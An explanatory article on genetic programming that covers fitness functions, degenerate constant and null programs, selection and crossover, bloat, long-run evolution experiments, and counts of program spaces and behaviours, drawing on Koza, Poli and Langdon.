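# Genetic programming: searching for programs by evolution, and choosing fitness functions that do not reward doing nothing

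## What is genetic programming, and what must a person supply before it can run?

Genetic programming is a method of searching for a computer program. A computer makes a population of programs at random, runs each one, scores it, and makes new programs from copies and pieces of the better ones. It repeats this until some program scores well enough or time runs out. The person who sets up the search decides what the programs may consist of and how to score them, but doesn't write the program.

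Genetic programming is a branch of evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques that borrow selection and inheritance with variation from biology. It breeds programs, whereas other branches breed strings of bits or lists of numbers. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, define a program broadly as any data structure that a computer can run directly, or that a compiler or interpreter can make runnable. The search cuts and joins programs as data, and runs them as code to test what they do.

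### One small task

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) uses the example of a program that takes a number x between −1 and +1 and returns x² + x + 1. A programmer could type this formula directly, but in genetic programming the person specifies how to score an answer and leaves the search to find the formula. The example is artificial because the formula is already known. In practice, the right answers usually come from measurements, and nobody knows the formula behind them. Fitting a formula to numbers in this way is called symbolic regression.

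The person first chooses a primitive set, the parts from which the search can build programs. Here it contains four functions (addition, subtraction, multiplication and a version of division) and two kinds of terminal (the input x and random constants between −5 and +5). A program is any expression that these parts can form. Most systems store a program as a tree, with functions at the branching points and terminals at the leaves. The tree for x² + 1 has an addition at the top, with one branch leading to a multiplication of x by x and the other to the constant 1. The program space is the set of all trees that the parts allow, up to some size limit.

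Next comes the score. Poli and his co-authors take 21 values of x, from −1.0 to +1.0 in steps of 0.1. Each value is a fitness case, one input on which the computer runs the program. The fitness function is the rule that turns the program's behaviour on these cases into a number. For this task it adds up the errors:

error(p) = |p(x₁) − t(x₁)| + |p(x₂) − t(x₂)| + … + |p(x₂₁) − t(x₂₁)|, where t(x) = x² + x + 1

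A smaller total is better, and zero is a perfect fit. The evaluator is the code that runs each program on the cases and computes the total. The fitness function is the rule that this code is meant to apply, and a faulty evaluator computes something different.

The example has a population of four random programs, where a real run would have thousands. These four programs are generation 0, and each later generation is the population that replaces the one before it.

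| Program in generation 0 | Total error over the 21 cases |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2, whatever the input | 17.98 |
| x | 28.7 |

None of the four programs is right, and the best is a straight line. But their scores differ, and the search has only those differences to guide it. In the next generation, the search joins a piece of x + 1 to a piece of x² + 1 and gets x² + x + 1, which has an error of zero. Poli and colleagues warn that such quick success is contrived; a real run is not guaranteed to find an exact answer.

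### The five preparatory steps

John Koza, whose 1992 book gave the method its standard form, reduced the person's part to a short list. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, give it as five preparatory steps. The person must specify:

1. the terminals, such as inputs, constants and functions that take no arguments;
2. the functions;
3. the fitness measure;
4. the parameters of the run, above all the size of the population;
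5. the rule for stopping, and for choosing which program to keep as the result.

The terminals and functions together form a small programming language, usually far narrower than those people use to write software. For a robot that mops a floor, it might contain commands to move, turn and swish the mop. The language must be rich enough to express a solution. Arithmetic, x and a few whole numbers, for example, can approximate the exponential function but never equal it. Because genetic programming combines these pieces at random, every function must also accept whatever any other function might return, and must never crash.

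That last demand leads to some odd conventions. Division in the worked example is "protected", meaning it returns 1 when the divisor is zero. In a robot problem, the instruction to move forward may do nothing if a wall is in the way. These conventions are sensible, but they let some meaningless programs return a fixed value or stand still where ordinary software would halt with an error. Protected division also gives programs an easy way to produce the constant 1, since x divided by x is 1 for every x, which Poli and colleagues consider a convenience.

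The fitness measure may be an error, as above, the fuel a controller burns before it reaches a target, or the winnings of a game-playing program. The evaluator usually runs each program on several fitness cases, such as different starting positions for a robot. Many practical measures combine two or more conflicting aims.

The choice of run parameters depends mostly on the available computing power. Poli and colleagues advise a population of at least 500 and report that runs typically last between ten and fifty generations. They estimate the running time as roughly the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases. One run of 50 generations, with 500 programs of 20 nodes each and 21 cases, therefore executes about 10.5 million nodes. Because running time grows in proportion to the number of cases, a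 person whose tests are slow has a reason to use few of them.

The worked example stops when a program's error drops below 0.1. A run normally also has a limit on generations, and its result is the best program found at any point.

Koza and Poli explain that the first two of the five steps, choosing the terminals and functions, define the space to search. The third, the fitness measure, implicitly defines the goal, and the last two are administrative. In their example from electronics, the same transistors, capacitors and resistors can make an amplifier, a filter or a voltage reference circuit, so a person who wants an amplifier has to express that in the fitness measure. Koza and his collaborators later built a version, the Genetic Programming Problem Solver, with a generic set of functions and terminals. It relieves the user of the first two steps, but the user must still supply the fitness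 measure.

A default value chosen in step 2 or a size limit set in step 4 also affects which programs turn up, but neither is used to rank one program above another. Once a run has begun, the person usually doesn't intervene, except perhaps to stop it, so anything they forgot to include in the score stays out for the whole run.

### Where the method comes from

Alan Turing described the idea before anyone had tried it. In 1948, in a passage that McDermott and O'Reilly reprint, he wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. In 1950 he proposed experimenting with one "child machine" after another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. A person was therefore the judge, and McDermott and O'Reilly remark that Turing did not envisage a fitness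 function that a computer could calculate. Replacing the person with code makes it practical to score thousands of programs, but it also removes the only participant who would notice if the winning program were absurd.

In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, then a medical student, made an early attempt to have a computer find its own programs. Working at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, he used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer named Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". The machine altered its own instructions at random, guided partly by the results of each trial. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quotes him as saying that the machine had succeeded on its problems, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about."

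The figures in *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper about speeding up the process, make his dissatisfaction easy to understand. Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks he could think of. A task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. If one part comes right by chance once in N trials, two independent parts come right together once in N² trials. This calculation assumes that a program gets no credit for having only one part right. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) reported in *A Learning Machine* that grading individual instructions could ease this difficulty somewhat, and that it also helped to split a problem up and take the parts in order of difficulty.

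During the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that switch between a fixed number of states as inputs arrive. McDermott and O'Reilly think this was probably the first successful genetic programming. Cramer (1985) later tried to evolve programs that multiply two numbers. In his first language, a program was a flat list of statements. Recombining these lists caused problems, so he devised a second language that nested statements inside one another, which made programs into trees whose whole branches could be swapped. The search produced a multiplier 72% more often than a control sample did. Cramer also stopped programs that ran too long, and used the score to limit their size.

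Koza's 1992 book turned genetic programming into a field. According to McDermott and O'Reilly, its main novelties were probably exchanging branches between trees and a large set of worked test problems. In the book and later research, Koza used the method to recover formulas from data, learn logical functions, and steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. He kept random mutation to a minimum so that nobody could mistake the method for plain random search.

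### What people use it for

Practitioners have since applied genetic programming to industrial control, finance, medicine, image processing and many other fields. The evolved program can also be a set of instructions for building something else, which is how the method produces circuits and antennas. Koza and Poli list 36 results they call human-competitive, meaning each meets at least one of eight outside standards, such as that it would qualify for a patent or equals a published scientific result. Koza and Poli have a stake in the method, but the standards do not depend on their opinion of it.

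In 2025 and 2026, the classical method is still used for symbolic regression because it returns a formula a person can read. A newer method, LLM-driven program evolution, uses the same loop of scoring and selection, but a large language model, trained on large amounts of text and code, writes the new candidates, replacing random variation. These candidates are often ordinary source code, and a person must still supply the function that scores them.

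### The intended goal and the fitness function

The intended goal is what the person running the search wants. The fitness function is what the computer calculates. In the small task the two look identical, but they are not. The goal covers every x between −1 and +1, and the score covers 21 of them. Take the correct formula and add to it the term

c × (x − x₁) × (x − x₂) × … × (x − x₂₁)

where x₁ to x₂₁ are the fitness cases and c is any number. On each case one of the brackets is zero, so the whole term vanishes and the total error is exactly zero. Between the cases, a large enough c makes the program as wrong as one likes. A random search is unlikely to stumble on so long an expression. If it did, the score could not tell that program from the right one, and the run would stop and return it.

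According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people select by it. This applies to genetic programming, which uses a fitness measure to select programs in every generation.

A degenerate solution is a program that scores well while plainly failing the intended goal. Some are elaborate, like the one above, but two very simple kinds of program are often degenerate. A null program takes no action or returns nothing, like a mopping robot that stays where it is. A constant program gives the same output whatever its input. Both terms describe a program's behaviour, not its length, so a program with hundreds of nodes is still constant if its inputs never affect its output. Either kind is a degenerate solution only if it scores well.

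One program in the worked example always returns 2, and it scores poorly. In the next generation, a random change makes it always return 1. Its error falls from 17.98 to 11.0, the lowest any constant can achieve, because 1 is the median of the 21 right answers. The program x² + 1 also has an error of 11.0, so the two are equally good parents by score, even though the first ignores its input and the second already has the squared term the answer needs.

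## How does a run turn random programs into better ones?

In the standard form of genetic programming, a program's score affects only one thing: how likely the computer is to use that program as a parent. Chance settles the rest, including which piece of a parent goes into a child and where it lands. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
population = N random programs
repeat
    run every program on the fitness cases and compute its score
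    if one of them beats the best program so far, save a copy of it
    if the saved program is good enough, or time is up, return it and stop
    make N new programs, picking a method at random for each:
        about 90%   crossover of two parents
        about 1%    mutation of one parent
        the rest    an exact copy of one parent
    population = the N new programs
```

These are the traditional shares. Poli and colleagues add that an even mix of crossover and several kinds of mutation also appears to work well.

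### Programs as trees

Trees suit this procedure because the computer can cut them anywhere. Any node together with everything below it, called a subtree, is a complete expression that could run by itself. If the computer instead cut the text "x × x + 1" at random, one piece might be "× x +", which is not a valid expression.

To run a tree, the computer works out the lowest nodes first and passes their values upwards. For 1 + (x × x) at x = 0.5, the multiplication gives 0.25 and the addition gives 1.25. The right answer in the small task is 1.75, so this case adds 0.5 to the program's error.

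Because crossover cuts and joins programs freely, every function also has to accept any argument. For example, an "if" function takes a test and two values, and returns the first value if the test is true and the second if it is false. Crossover will eventually put a number where the test belongs. The designer can treat negative numbers as false and all others as true, or instead use a function of four numbers a, b, c and d that returns c if a is less than b, and otherwise d. The designer can also label every function with the types it takes and returns, and let crossover exchange only subtrees of matching type, but this needs a more complicated system.

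Instead of using protected functions, the evaluator could give a very bad score to any program that crashes. Poli and colleagues point out that this works badly when crashes are common, because most of the population then has nearly the same bad score and selection has little basis for choosing between programs.

### The first population

The computer builds each random tree from the root downwards, with a limit on depth, the number of steps from the root to the furthest leaf. Two simple methods, "full" and "grow", share one routine:

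```
make_tree(depth, method)
    if depth is 0, return a random terminal
    if method is "grow", then with chance T / (T + F) return a random terminal
    pick a random function
    give it one make_tree(depth - 1, method) for each of its arguments
    return the result
```

Here T is the number of terminals in the primitive set and F is the number of functions. The full method keeps choosing functions until it reaches the depth limit, so every leaf lies at the same depth. With two-argument functions, a full tree always has 7 nodes at depth 2 and 127 at depth 6. The grow method may end a branch early, so its trees vary more in shape, but their size is sensitive to the ratio of terminals to functions. The small task has four functions and two kinds of terminal, so a third of the trees this routine grows are a single leaf. With many more terminals than functions, nearly all of them would be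 tiny.

Koza combined the full and grow methods in "ramped half-and-half", which is still the usual choice. It builds half the trees with each method and spreads them over a range of depth limits, commonly 2 to 6.

Every method of creating the first population favors some kinds of programs over others. Ramped half-and-half tends to produce bushy trees, which helps on problems where every input matters equally. It does poorly on Koza's ant-trail problem, partly because the smallest solution has a more irregular shape and partly because many of the starting trees are too small. A person who already has a fairly good program can also put it into the first population. A single copy among random trees may take over the population within a few generations or be lost by chance, so practitioners usually fill the whole population with copies or mutated copies of it.

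### Choosing parents

Tournament selection is the most common way to choose a parent. The computer draws a few programs at random and keeps the one with the best score. Crossover needs two parents, so it takes two tournaments.

A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. Suppose the population is 500, each tournament has seven programs, and the computer makes every child by crossover, which requires 1,000 tournaments per generation. The best program wins about 14 of them on average, and a program in the middle of the ranking wins about 0.2. An outstanding program therefore cannot take over the next generation at once. Programs with equal scores are equally likely to become parents, whatever they do.

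An older method, fitness-proportionate or "roulette-wheel" selection, selects each program with probability proportional to its score, so the descendants of a single excellent program can quickly fill the population. Lexicase selection, a more recent method, compares programs on one fitness case at a time.

### Crossover, mutation and copying

Subtree crossover copies two parents and picks a random node in each copy. It then replaces the subtree at the chosen node of the first copy with the subtree at the chosen node of the second. This produces one child, which has the root of the first parent.

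A tree of two-argument functions has one more leaf than it has functions. If crossover picks every node with equal probability, more than half of the cuts fall on a leaf, and many crossovers only swap one leaf for another. Koza therefore suggested picking a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10% of the time.

Subtree mutation replaces a random subtree with a new random one. Point mutation changes single nodes, such as by replacing an addition with a multiplication, without changing the tree's shape. Researchers disagree about how much mutation helps. Koza left it out of his early experiments, but several later studies found that it matched or beat crossover on simple problems. Luke and Spector concluded that how much it helps depends on the problem and the details of the system.

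Copying passes a selected parent on unchanged. The best program can still be lost, because it may never be drawn for a tournament, so the procedure saves it separately.

### The small task, worked by hand

In the small task, a natural way to score a program p is by the area between its curve and the target's, which is the integral of |p(x) − (x² + x + 1)| from −1 to +1. For the program x + 1, the gap at each point is x², so the area is 2/3. Poli and colleagues use the sum of 21 errors instead because the integral is often impractical to calculate for real problems.

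| Program | Tree in the sample run | Area between curves | Sum of 21 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | (x + 1) − 0 | 0.67 | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | 1 + (x × x) | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 2 + 0 | 1.70 | 17.98 |
| x | x × (−1 − (−2)) | 2.67 | 28.7 |

The points lie 0.1 apart, so a tenth of each sum roughly equals the area. This estimate is slightly high because it counts the two end points in full, although each has only half a step of the interval beside it. The sum and the area rank the programs in the same order.

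Suppose the computer chose parents from these four by tournaments of two, in which the same program could be drawn twice. The chances of winning would be 7/16 for x + 1, 5/16 for x² + 1, 3/16 for the constant 2 and 1/16 for x. The book's sample run instead uses roulette-wheel selection, which also gives every program some chance of being chosen.

The sample run makes four children. One is a copy of x + 1. Another is made by mutating 2 + 0, replacing the 2 with x / x, which gives the constant 1. The other two come from crossover.

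One crossover produces a child worse than its better parent. The computer selects the trees for (x + 1) − 0 and x, then replaces x + 1 in the first with the x from the second. The child, x − 0, has an error of 28.7, compared with 7.7 for (x + 1) − 0.

The other crossover produces the answer. The computer replaces one x leaf of the receiving parent, 1 + (x × x), with the subtree x + 1. The child is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which multiplies out to x² + x + 1, so the run stops.

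This success was less of a fluke than it looks. Each of the two parents has five nodes, so there are 25 pairs of cutting points:

| Child of 1 + (x × x) and (x + 1) − 0 | Error | Pairs that give it |
|---|---|---|
| x² + x + 1 | 0 | 6 |
| x + 1 | 7.7 | 5 |
| x² + 1 | 11.0 | 3 |
| the constant 1 | 11.0 | 4 |
| x + 2 | 13.3 | 2 |
| the constant 2 | 17.98 | 1 |
| x² or x² + x | 21.0 | 2 |
| x or the constant 0 | 28.7 | 2 |

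If crossover is equally likely to cut at any node, it has a 24% chance of producing the right formula. Koza's 90/10 rule, which picks functions 90% of the time and leaves 10%, lowers this to 9%, because success requires cutting at a leaf in one parent and a function in the other. Constant programs are exactly as common as correct ones among the 25 possible offspring.

### Why programs grow

If nothing limits their size, programs in a run usually grow far beyond what their task needs. Average size tends to stay fairly steady for some generations, then rises quickly without a matching rise in score, which is called bloat. Growth alone is not bloat, since a small random program may have to become larger to do its job. Bloated programs take longer to run, are hard to read, and may do badly on new cases.

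Much of the added code is inert. For example, a subtree multiplied by zero has no effect on the result, however large it is. Researchers call such code introns, after the stretches of DNA that do not code for protein.

According to one family of explanations, inert code protects a program's children. Most crossovers that change a good program's behaviour damage it. If nine tenths of a program is inert, nine tenths of random cuts land in inert code and leave the child with its parent's score. Large programs therefore have more successful children than small ones with the same score. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that this protection also makes a program harder to improve.

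Poli and colleagues' review gives three rival explanations for why programs grow longer. One, "removal bias", is that inert code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees. Replacing one of these subtrees by crossover does no harm, and the new piece is larger on average, so harmless crossovers tend to lengthen programs. Another, from Langdon and Poli, is based on how many programs there are of each length. Beyond a certain size, the proportion of programs with any given score hardly changes, but there are vastly more long programs than short ones, so a search that drifts among equally good programs mostly finds longer ones.

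The most recent account in that review is "crossover bias". Subtree crossover removes as much code as it adds on average, but it spreads sizes unevenly and produces many tiny programs. On most real problems, tiny programs cannot score well, so selection discards them and the average size of the rest rises each generation.

An equation narrows the argument. For selection combined with the usual subtree crossover, the expected average size in the next generation is

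E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

where μ is average size, ℓ runs over all sizes, and p(ℓ, t) is the chance that a parent chosen in generation t has size ℓ. In words, children are on average as large as the selected parents. If half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 30, the average is 20. If selection picks the larger ones 55% of the time, the next average is 21. Crossover alone cannot move it. Any explanation of bloat has to say why larger programs become parents more often than their numbers warrant.

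*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) gives evidence on that point. Langdon evolved programs to compute a logical function of six inputs, two of which select which of the other four to output. He tested each program on all 64 input combinations. He used a population of 500 programs, tournaments of seven, and crossover only, and kept the runs going long after they had found perfect programs. In a typical run, 6,695 children scored worse than their two perfect parents. In 90% of these cases, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average.

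The damaging crossovers also tended to remove more code than they added, but this effect was much smaller. So these children failed mainly because they came from small parents, which fits the protection explanation better than crossover bias, at least this late in a run. Selection then removed the failures, which were smaller than average, so the average size slowly rose. When every program had the same score, selection was random and trees were as likely to shrink as to grow.

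### Keeping programs small

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on size or depth, but some ways of enforcing it can favour large programs. Many systems return a copy of the parent when a child is too large. Parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so they get copied most often, and the population fills up with programs that only just fit. Poli and colleagues recommend giving the oversized child a score of zero or trying the crossover again. They also suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and setting the limit 50% to 200% above that.

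Parsimony pressure, the best-known alternative, subtracts a penalty from the score:

adjusted score = f − c × ℓ

where f is the original score, with higher values better, ℓ is the program's size, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c is too small, programs still bloat; if it is too large, tiny useless programs win.

Poli and McPhee found a way to calculate c instead of guessing it. Under roulette-wheel selection, the equation for average size implies that the average changes in proportion to the covariance of size and score, which measures how strongly the two rise together. Subtracting c × ℓ from every score lowers that covariance by c times the variance of size, so the covariance becomes zero when c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ). If the system recalculates c in every generation, the average size should stay where it started, apart from a little drift.

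The "Tarpeian" method picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and gives them a score of zero without running them, which also saves computing time. Another approach restricts crossover so that the inserted subtree can't be much larger than the one it replaces.

### Runs of up to a million generations

Ordinary runs end after a few dozen generations. Langdon removed the usual limits to see what would happen if evolution went on. His 2017 runs on the six-input function lasted up to 100,000 generations, and some programs passed 100 million nodes. Nearly all of those nodes had no effect on the output. In one run, the part of the tree that did affect the output averaged 497 nodes, clustered around the root, and barely changed over a hundred generations.

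Large subtrees that always give the same value surround this working part. Logical functions produce them easily. For example, any input AND its own opposite gives 0, and 0 AND anything else also gives 0. Changes below such a point rarely matter. Over 500 generations of a typical run, 99.6% of children differed from their parent only in code beneath a constant subtree.

Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved arithmetic programs, whose scores can improve by tiny amounts. The target was x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², tested at 48 points. Some runs lasted a million generations, and the largest trees had almost 400 million nodes. All ten runs with a population of 4,000 programs hit a memory limit of 15 million nodes. Between generations 10 and 1,000, tree size grew roughly as a power of the generation number, with exponents from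 1.1 to 1.9. Nine of these ten runs came within 0.01 of the target at every test point, and many kept finding small improvements to the end.

The eleven runs with populations of 48 did much worse, and none solved the problem. In one run of a million generations, the best program from generation 19 onward returned about 0.077 whatever the input. The target varies only between 0 and about 0.15 on this interval, so 0.077 is never far off, but it came within 0.01 of the target at only four of the 48 points. Programs that matched more points had appeared in the first 19 generations, but their average error was larger and they died out.

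With further speed-ups, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, evolved programs of more than 2 billion instructions and a depth of 20,000. Improvements continued, but the programs' depth limited them. *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021) explains why. A change deep in a tree must alter the result of every function above it to affect the output, but most functions lose some information about their inputs, so after enough levels nothing of the change is left. The score then stays the same, and selection cannot separate useful changes from useless ones. The paper proposes building large systems from many shallow programs, with most changes within 10 to 100 levels of the output.

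These experiments used only crossover and did not control program size, so they are a poor guide to how large programs get in practice. But they show that a population can spend most of its time exchanging code that has no effect.

### Other ways to store a program

A system can store programs as trees or in other forms, and the form determines which programs a single mutation or crossover can turn into one another. Using a language model to write the new programs also changes which programs are reachable in one step.

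| Representation | What the computer stores | What a single change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Functions nested inside functions | Replace one complete sub-expression and leave the others as they were |
| Linear | A list of instructions that read and write a few memory slots, or registers | Alter one instruction or a block of them, and with it the values that later instructions read |
| Cartesian | Integers that give the function at each position on a grid and the positions its inputs come from | Redirect one input, which can connect or disconnect a whole part of the program |
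| Grammar-based | The grammar rules that produce the program, as a tree or as a list of integers | In a tree of rules, exchange only parts of the same grammatical kind; in a list, change the meaning of everything that follows |
| Stack-based | Instructions that take values from stacks and put results back, with one stack for each type of data | Change which values later instructions find on the stacks |

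Linear programs resemble the machine code that processors execute, and those written in machine code can run several orders of magnitude faster than trees. They may also suffer less from the information loss that stalls evolution in deep trees. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) describes runs of 100,000 generations on a time-series problem, in which programs grew to 4 million instructions. The runs typically still found hundreds of improvements in their later stages. Almost all the instructions moved information between registers without losing any.

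Programs in the stack-based language Push can put pieces of their own code on a stack and manipulate them, so a program can build its own offspring. In Cartesian genetic programming, a program can use one intermediate result in several places, whereas a tree must repeat the subtree that computes it.

Grammars keep nonsensical combinations out of the search, though Poli and colleagues warn that this doesn't always make good programs easier to reach. A grammar rule may forbid the intermediate programs that lead to them.

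In grammatical evolution, the version that stores integers, changing one integer can have no effect or can change much of the program. Each integer selects one of the options open at that point, by its remainder after division by the number of options. In one book's example, the list 39, 7, 2, 83, 66, 92, 57, 80, 47, 94 produces the program (z × x) × sin(z × t). Replacing the 7 with a 9 leaves the program the same, because there are two options at that point and both numbers are odd. Replacing it with an 8 selects the other option, so every later integer is used for a different choice, and the program becomes z × sin((z − z) × t), which is always zero.

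## How many programs are there, and what do most of them do?

A genetic programming run can try only a tiny fraction of the programs its primitive set allows. But many of those programs behave identically, and a large share return the same value for every input.

### Counting the trees

Suppose that every function takes two arguments, as in the small task. A tree with n functions then has n + 1 leaves, because each added function takes the place of one leaf and brings two new ones. To specify a tree, a person must choose its shape, a function for each branching point and a terminal for each leaf. With F functions and T terminals to choose from,

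number of trees = C(n) × Fⁿ × Tⁿ⁺¹

where C(n) is the number of shapes, known as a Catalan number. To find it, put one function at the root and divide the other n − 1 between the left and right branches in every possible way. With three functions, two are left over. Both can go left (two shapes), both can go right (two more), or one can go each way (one shape), so C(3) = 5. The general formula is C(n) = (2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!).

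The small task has four functions and two terminals, if all the random constants count as one terminal. A run of 50 generations with 1,000 programs each makes 50,000 evaluations. The last column shows how much of the space those evaluations would cover if no program were repeated.

| Functions in the tree | Shapes | Trees | Most that 50,000 evaluations can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | all of them |
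| 5 | 42 | 2.8 million | 1.8% |
| 10 | 16,796 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 1 in 720 million |
| 20 | 6.6 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 3 × 10²³ |

Adding one function to a tree with ten functions multiplies the number of possible trees by 28. The factor is about 30 for a tree with twenty functions and nearly 32 for large trees. It approaches 4 × F × T, so the number of trees grows faster when there are more inputs. A computer that tested a million programs a second would take about 14 months to test every tree with ten functions and about 480 trillion years to test every tree with twenty.

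### Programs and behaviours

Two programs have the same behaviour if they give the same output for every input. Duplicates appear even among trees with only one function. The four functions of the small task, the input x and the constant 1 form 16 such trees, but these have only ten different behaviours. Three of the trees (x × 1, 1 × x and x / 1) return x, and three others (1 × 1, 1 / 1 and x / x) return 1. In all, six of the 16 are constant programs.

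Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, measured this duplication in formulas of practical interest. Their primitive set had the four arithmetic operations, reciprocals, powers, one variable, and placeholders for constants that a separate routine fits to the data. They generated every formula up to a given length and rewrote each one algebraically in a standard form, so that x(x + p) and px + x² count as one formula. They found 80,407 distinct formulas up to a length of 10 nodes, and about 50 times as many trees. Up to 12 nodes, they found 1,083,803 distinct formulas. The ratio of trees to formulas grows exponentially with length. The method misses some duplicates, so the true number of behaviours is a little lower. An ordinary desktop computer could list all the distinct formulas up to length 12 in five to ten hours.

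A logical function of n true-or-false inputs gives an answer, also true or false, for each of 2ⁿ input combinations, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible behaviours. That makes 256 functions of three inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of six inputs, and 2²⁰⁴⁸ of eleven inputs, a number with 617 digits.

With three inputs, programs far outnumber behaviours. Using AND, OR, NAND and NOR (the last two are AND and OR with the result reversed), there are about 7.5 × 10³¹ trees with 20 functions, but only 256 possible behaviours. With eleven inputs, there are more behaviours than programs unless the trees are very large. The same four functions form fewer than 2²⁰⁰⁵ trees with up to 270 functions, while there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible behaviours, so trees of this size can produce fewer than one in a trillion of them.

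The same shortage occurs however programs are represented, not just with trees. Thomas English cites a standard counting result that fewer than one in 2ᵏ long strings can be compressed by more than k bits. An eleven-input function is a string of 2,048 answers, so fewer than one in a million can be described in under 2,028 bits, in any language. Nearly all possible functions are therefore patternless tables of answers that no short program can reproduce. People rarely want such functions; for example, the eleven-input multiplexer, a common test problem in which three inputs select which of the other eight to output, can be built from only a few dozen functions.

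Programs fall into even fewer groups by score than by behaviour. On a six-input task with all 64 input combinations as fitness cases, the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible behaviours share only 65 possible scores.

### Beyond a certain size, length hardly matters

A larger program space contains more solutions but also more failures. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) measured how the proportions of each change with program length. For the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, they ran every tree of up to 13 nodes built from AND, OR, NAND and NOR. For longer trees, up to 255 nodes, they sampled 10 million at random at each length.

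A program needs some minimum size to compute a given function, and harder functions need larger programs. Above that size, the proportion of programs that compute the function rises quickly and then levels off. The easiest functions are an exception, since they are common among short programs and their proportion falls to a steady level as length increases. Once the proportion is steady, a random program of 200 nodes is about as likely to compute a particular function as one of 100 nodes. Guessing longer programs at random therefore doesn't improve the odds, even though the number of solutions grows exponentially with length.

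Their six-input results show what sort of programs make up these steady proportions. One task was even parity, where the right answer is "true" if an even number of the inputs are true. About 90% of programs scored exactly 32 out of 64, and the best score in any of the samples was 37. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.34. If every behaviour were equally likely, it would be 4, the same as for the number of heads in 64 coin tosses.

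Constant programs score 32 on this task, but they made up only 18.6% of the trees. Any program that ignores at least one input also scores 32, however it uses the others. Changing an ignored input changes the right answer but not the program's answer, so the program is right on exactly one of each pair of cases that differ only in that input.

The number of cases on which random programs return "true" also suggests that they often ignore inputs. A program that ignores one input returns "true" on an even number of the 64 cases, and a program that ignores two does so on a multiple of four. Langdon and Poli found that each odd count occurred in about 0.3% of programs, whereas counts of 0, 32 and 64 each occurred in about 10%.

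The steady proportions depend on the primitive set and on the shapes of the trees. When Langdon and Poli added XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two arguments is true, parity functions became much more common. Among full trees, in which every leaf lies at the same depth, 35% of programs were constant, nearly twice the share among all trees. Full trees are a negligible part of the program space. Of the about 15 quadrillion tree shapes with 31 functions, only one is full. But ramped half-and-half, the usual way to create a run's initial programs, makes at least half its trees full.

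Langdon and Poli tested 261 problems and acknowledged that this did not prove the pattern holds in general. Langdon later proved it for linear programs, which are lists of instructions, and showed what the programs converge to.

### Why almost all long linear programs are constant

A linear program in Langdon's model runs on a small computer whose memory holds the inputs at the start. Each instruction reads part of the memory, calculates a value and writes it to memory, overwriting what was there. After the last instruction, the output register contains the answer.

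When a program is run on two different inputs, the contents of memory differ between the two runs at first. If an instruction makes them identical, they stay identical, because the remaining instructions are the same in both runs and use only what is in memory. The program then gives the same answer for both inputs. Random instructions keep producing such mergers and can never undo one, so a long enough random program gives the same answer for every input.

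Langdon illustrates this with the smallest possible machine. Its memory is a single bit, which holds the input at the start and the output at the end. It has four instructions: CLEAR sets the bit to 0, SET sets it to 1, TOGGLE reverses it, and NOP does nothing. A single CLEAR or SET anywhere in the program erases the input for good. The output depends on the input only if all the instructions are NOP or TOGGLE, and each random instruction has a one-half chance of being one of those. For a random program of length l,

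chance that the program is not constant = (1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ˡ

| Length | Constant programs | Programs that return the input | Programs that reverse the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 31/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 10 | 1,023/1,024 | 1/2,048 | 1/2,048 |

At length 10, one program in 1,024 still uses its input. The number of such programs grows from 2 at length 1 to 1,024 at length 10, but the total number of programs grows from 4 to over a million.

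Testing these programs on a single input would not reveal the bias. For either input, exactly half of the programs output 0 and half output 1, at every length. Only running each program on both inputs reveals the bias toward giving the same answer twice. As Langdon puts it, an even distribution of outputs does not imply an even distribution of functions.

Larger machines lose information in the same way, though a single instruction rarely erases everything. Langdon also describes a machine with two one-bit registers and instructions that combine them by AND, OR, NAND or NOR and store the result in either register. The memory can start in four states. Whichever of the eight instructions runs first, two of those states lead to the same state, so only three distinct states remain.

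For a machine whose instructions change its memory in random ways, *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* gives 1.6 × n × 2ᴺ instructions as the length at which 90% of programs are constant, where n is the number of input bits and N is the number of bits of memory. That is about 820 instructions with 2 input bits and 8 bits of memory, and about 55 billion with 8 input bits and 32 bits of memory. Much shorter programs can come close to the limit if the machine uses AND, OR, NAND and NOR. *Convergence Rates for the Distribution of Program Outputs* (Langdon, 2002) derives separate bounds for five kinds of computer, ranging from exponential in the memory size to less than N log N. So "almost all programs are constant" is exact only in the limit, and how well it describes programs of practical length depends on the machine.

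### Protected inputs, trees and reversible machines

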